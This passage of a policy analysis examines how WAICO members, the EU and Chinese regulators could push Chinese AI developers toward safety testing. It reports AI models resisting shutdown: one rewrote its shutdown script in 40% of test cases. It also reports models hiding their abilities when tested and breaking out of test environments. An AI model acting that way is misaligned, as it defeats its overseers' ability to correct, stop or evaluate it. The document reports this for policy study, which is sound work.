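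Malaysia seems to have little reason to agree to the second request, since WAICO has little to offer in return. Five Southeast Asian countries signed WAICO's agreement at its founding, but Singapore and Thailand didn't, according to The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*. A developer that disliked Malaysia's tests could rent chips in Thailand instead, and Malaysia would lose the income without making the model any safer.

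The United States has far more leverage here because it can refuse to license the next shipment of chips, and it might well demand customer checks. Malaysia could then add a question about safety testing with little extra work, since operators would already be collecting information on those customers. But the United States would probably want the checks to exclude Chinese developers, who would then have no reason to show Malaysia any test results.

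If Malaysia adopted both requests and the customers stayed, its regulator would learn of large training runs that it currently doesn't know about. Some mid-sized Chinese developers would test their models earlier. Frontier developers would be affected only if they trained models in Malaysia.

### When the provider is the member to influence

WAICO has hardly any leverage over China itself, because China supplies the help that WAICO would have to withhold. B in the earlier inequality is therefore close to zero for China.

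But China does want things from the other members. In the CEIAS discussion, Veronika Blablová suggests that WAICO may serve China mainly by building a group of countries that support its positions at the UN and by opening channels for Chinese AI. The other members supply that support and the users for Chinese AI, so they could in principle ask for safer models in return.

#### Buying, voting and testing

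Procurement gives governments less leverage over Chinese developers because many Chinese models are free. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 pays Moonshot nothing, so Moonshot loses no revenue if the ministry stops using it. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the same discussion that open weights let Chinese models spread quickly but take away their developers' power to charge for them. A ministry has more leverage when it pays for hosted access or when a Chinese company wants to supply a national project. The Chinese government also treats worldwide adoption as a goal in itself, so a joint refusal by Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa to use Chinese models would matter to it even if no developer lost a sale.

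If China has no veto in the Council, the other members could also outvote it and adopt a guideline on testing. But governments that depend on Chinese trade and loans would be starting a dispute with China over a guideline that binds nobody. Members' public requests have been much more modest. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Kazakhstan offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office, and its government hopes membership will attract investment. No member appears to have publicly asked for anything from a Chinese developer.

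Members could share test results without a purchase or a vote. Any member can test an open-weight model in its own languages and publish what it finds. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August, Kimi K3 got around the controls on a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. By November, Moonshot was among the developers whose newest models had weaker hacking abilities. The British result may have contributed, but a more obvious cause is the export ban on some hacking models that China had proposed in the meantime. Britain also doesn't receive Chinese aid.

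The clearest example of a user country changing a Chinese developer's conduct comes from South Korea. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. Downloads resumed in late April, after the company revised its privacy terms. Getting that change took a law that applied to foreign companies, a regulator able to find the breach, and users the company wanted to keep. South Korea isn't in WAICO, and a privacy notice is far easier to change than a testing programme, but several WAICO members could meet the same three conditions without waiting for the Council.

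### What changes Chinese practice now

#### Standards and regulators

Most of the pressure on Chinese developers comes from their own government. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its first AI safety framework in 2024. That version already included a scenario in which AI obtains outside resources, copies itself and seeks power. The second version, published in September 2025, added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also identifies growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open-source models.

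The third version came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific than its predecessors about AI that acts against instructions. It describes models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities once they recognised a test, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, perhaps beyond human control. It also acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can send a fix to every copy.

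The same document calls innovation the first priority, and the framework isn't law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. A change to China's Cybersecurity Law in 2025 mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains. (Concordia AI is a research group in Beijing and Singapore that studies AI safety and tests models.)

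China is tightening its rules on AI agents. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

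Opinion in China is more divided than these documents suggest. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xi's speech in July contained his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically, but it is unclear whether he shares the concerns of safety researchers abroad. A major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape control but gives the risk medium-to-low priority because it considers such an escape unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans debate. He suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up to experience them, a remark that The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) criticises.

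WAICO can't have caused any of this, since most of it came before the organisation existed and the rest before it had an office. Framework 3.0 names WAICO as a platform for aligning countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, so China wants to use it to spread an approach it has already chosen to other members. If that approach includes tests for shutdown resistance, they could end up with a stricter standard than they would have written for themselves.

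Demands from American companies have mostly met with suspicion. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development in September, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. The newspaper added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a similar request from Brazil or Indonesia as a bid for American dominance. This is the best reason to think that WAICO's other members could have some influence if they chose to use it.

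#### What companies promised and did

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies explaining how they would handle severe risks. One was Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, whose deadline was February 2025. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published such a policy by December 2025, none of them from mainland China.

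In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They cover testing and dedicated safety teams, but without published policies, outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps its commitments.

Their conduct in 2026 was better than this record suggests. In August Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026)). The delay was short, and Z.ai set its length before finishing the tests, whereas a release threshold would have made publication depend on the results. Still, Z.ai delayed an open release for safety reasons even though it had never published the policy it promised.

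#### DeepSeek's outside test

The most detailed public evidence on a Chinese model comes from a test that its developer paid for, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

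The model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the leading closed and open-weight models in all five areas. Concordia warns that weaker capabilities don't necessarily make the model less risky to deploy. It found the model clearly more willing than the others to attempt persuasion on harmful topics. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. When attackers kept adjusting their methods to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

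In the shutdown test, in 40% of relevant cases, the model rewrote the script meant to switch it off. With external guardrails, it did so in 12%. The guardrails also recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points under attack, depending on the danger. The model often showed signs of recognising the shutdown test as a test, so it may behave differently in real use.

When a ministry in another WAICO member country downloads DeepSeek's model weights, it doesn't get the guardrails built into DeepSeek's protected service. The ministry can add its own, but no foreign government can do this for it. A course that taught officials to install and test guardrails would therefore improve safety even if DeepSeek changed nothing.

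One company's decision to commission a test doesn't establish a trend. Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers 15 developers worldwide. Headlines in Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, and in August that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. These results cover American models too, so they don't show that Chinese developers in particular are falling behind.

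The timing also limits what the DeepSeek assessment could achieve. If "0813" is the model's date, as it appears to be, the results came out 15 weeks later. They could inform users and the next version, but the model's release didn't depend on them.

### How the European Union reaches foreign developers

Developers must follow the EU's AI Act to sell in Europe, whether or not they receive assistance. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, which the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian example would perform in about four months. When independent experts finished drafting the EU's guide to these duties in 2025, they gave only American models as examples: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro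 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*).

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model or order its recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

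No fine or recall under these powers appears to have become public by late November 2026. The powers had then been in force for less than four months, which is too short to conclude much, and the Commission may be making requests in private. So far it has mainly obtained commitments from developers. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which offers one way to meet the duties. Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

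There is some indirect evidence that the Act has nevertheless influenced DeepSeek. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term. The five dangers in Concordia's assessment match those in the EU's Code, except that the Code groups chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones. Chinese researchers don't always use these categories. Those in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Concordia was also one of 20 organisations that the EU's AI Office chose for a workshop on what to require of outside evaluators.

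But Concordia doesn't explain why DeepSeek wanted the test. The company might have been preparing for China's own rules or trying to reassure customers. The EU's categories are also convenient for any evaluator who wants an international audience. If the Act was the reason, it has done more for outside testing at DeepSeek than any assistance programme has, even though there are no known fines under it.

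WAICO's larger members could try to copy the EU by setting rules for developers that sell in their markets. Brazil and Indonesia together have about 500 million people, more than the EU, but they are much poorer, so a developer would lose less by leaving. Such rules would also apply to American developers, whom WAICO can't reach because the United States isn't a member. But a developer might not offer its best model there, and a ban wouldn't remove open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

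### Slow influence on fast-moving developers

WAICO could still affect frontier developers indirectly. In February 2025, China launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Testers from Malaysia, Brazil and Kenya could help it test Chinese models in their own languages. A developer whose model failed in Malay or Portuguese would then hear about it from countries where China wants the model to succeed. If the testers met every few months, reporting such failures could become routine before anyone required it.

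Governments that ran testing offices would also have officials with a professional interest in stricter rules. Their interest would be weaker than that of the Philippine companies that lobbied for money-laundering controls because they were losing business. But a testing office in Nairobi, for example, would need results from developers to do its work, and it could support a binding rule if China or the UN later proposed one.

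The main argument against relying on this is that developers release models faster than international bodies act. WAICO took 355 days to go from Li Qiang's proposal to the first signatures. DeepSeek's version numbers suggest that it replaced one V4 Pro model with the next in 111 days, and at that pace it could have released three versions in the same period. If a habit of reporting took five years to develop, DeepSeek would release about 16 versions in the meantime. The most capable models also come from American companies, and a working group in Shanghai would not affect what those companies test.

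The delay matters less for rules that China is still writing. Its mandatory standard for agents would bind the developers that WAICO's other members can't reach, and those members could comment on it before it takes effect. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country must generally notify others of a new technical regulation that could significantly affect trade, and normally allows 60 days for comments. The WTO rules cover goods, so China might argue that they don't apply to software agents. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia could still ask to see the draft and propose that developers test their agents in Portuguese, Indonesian and Malay before exporting them.
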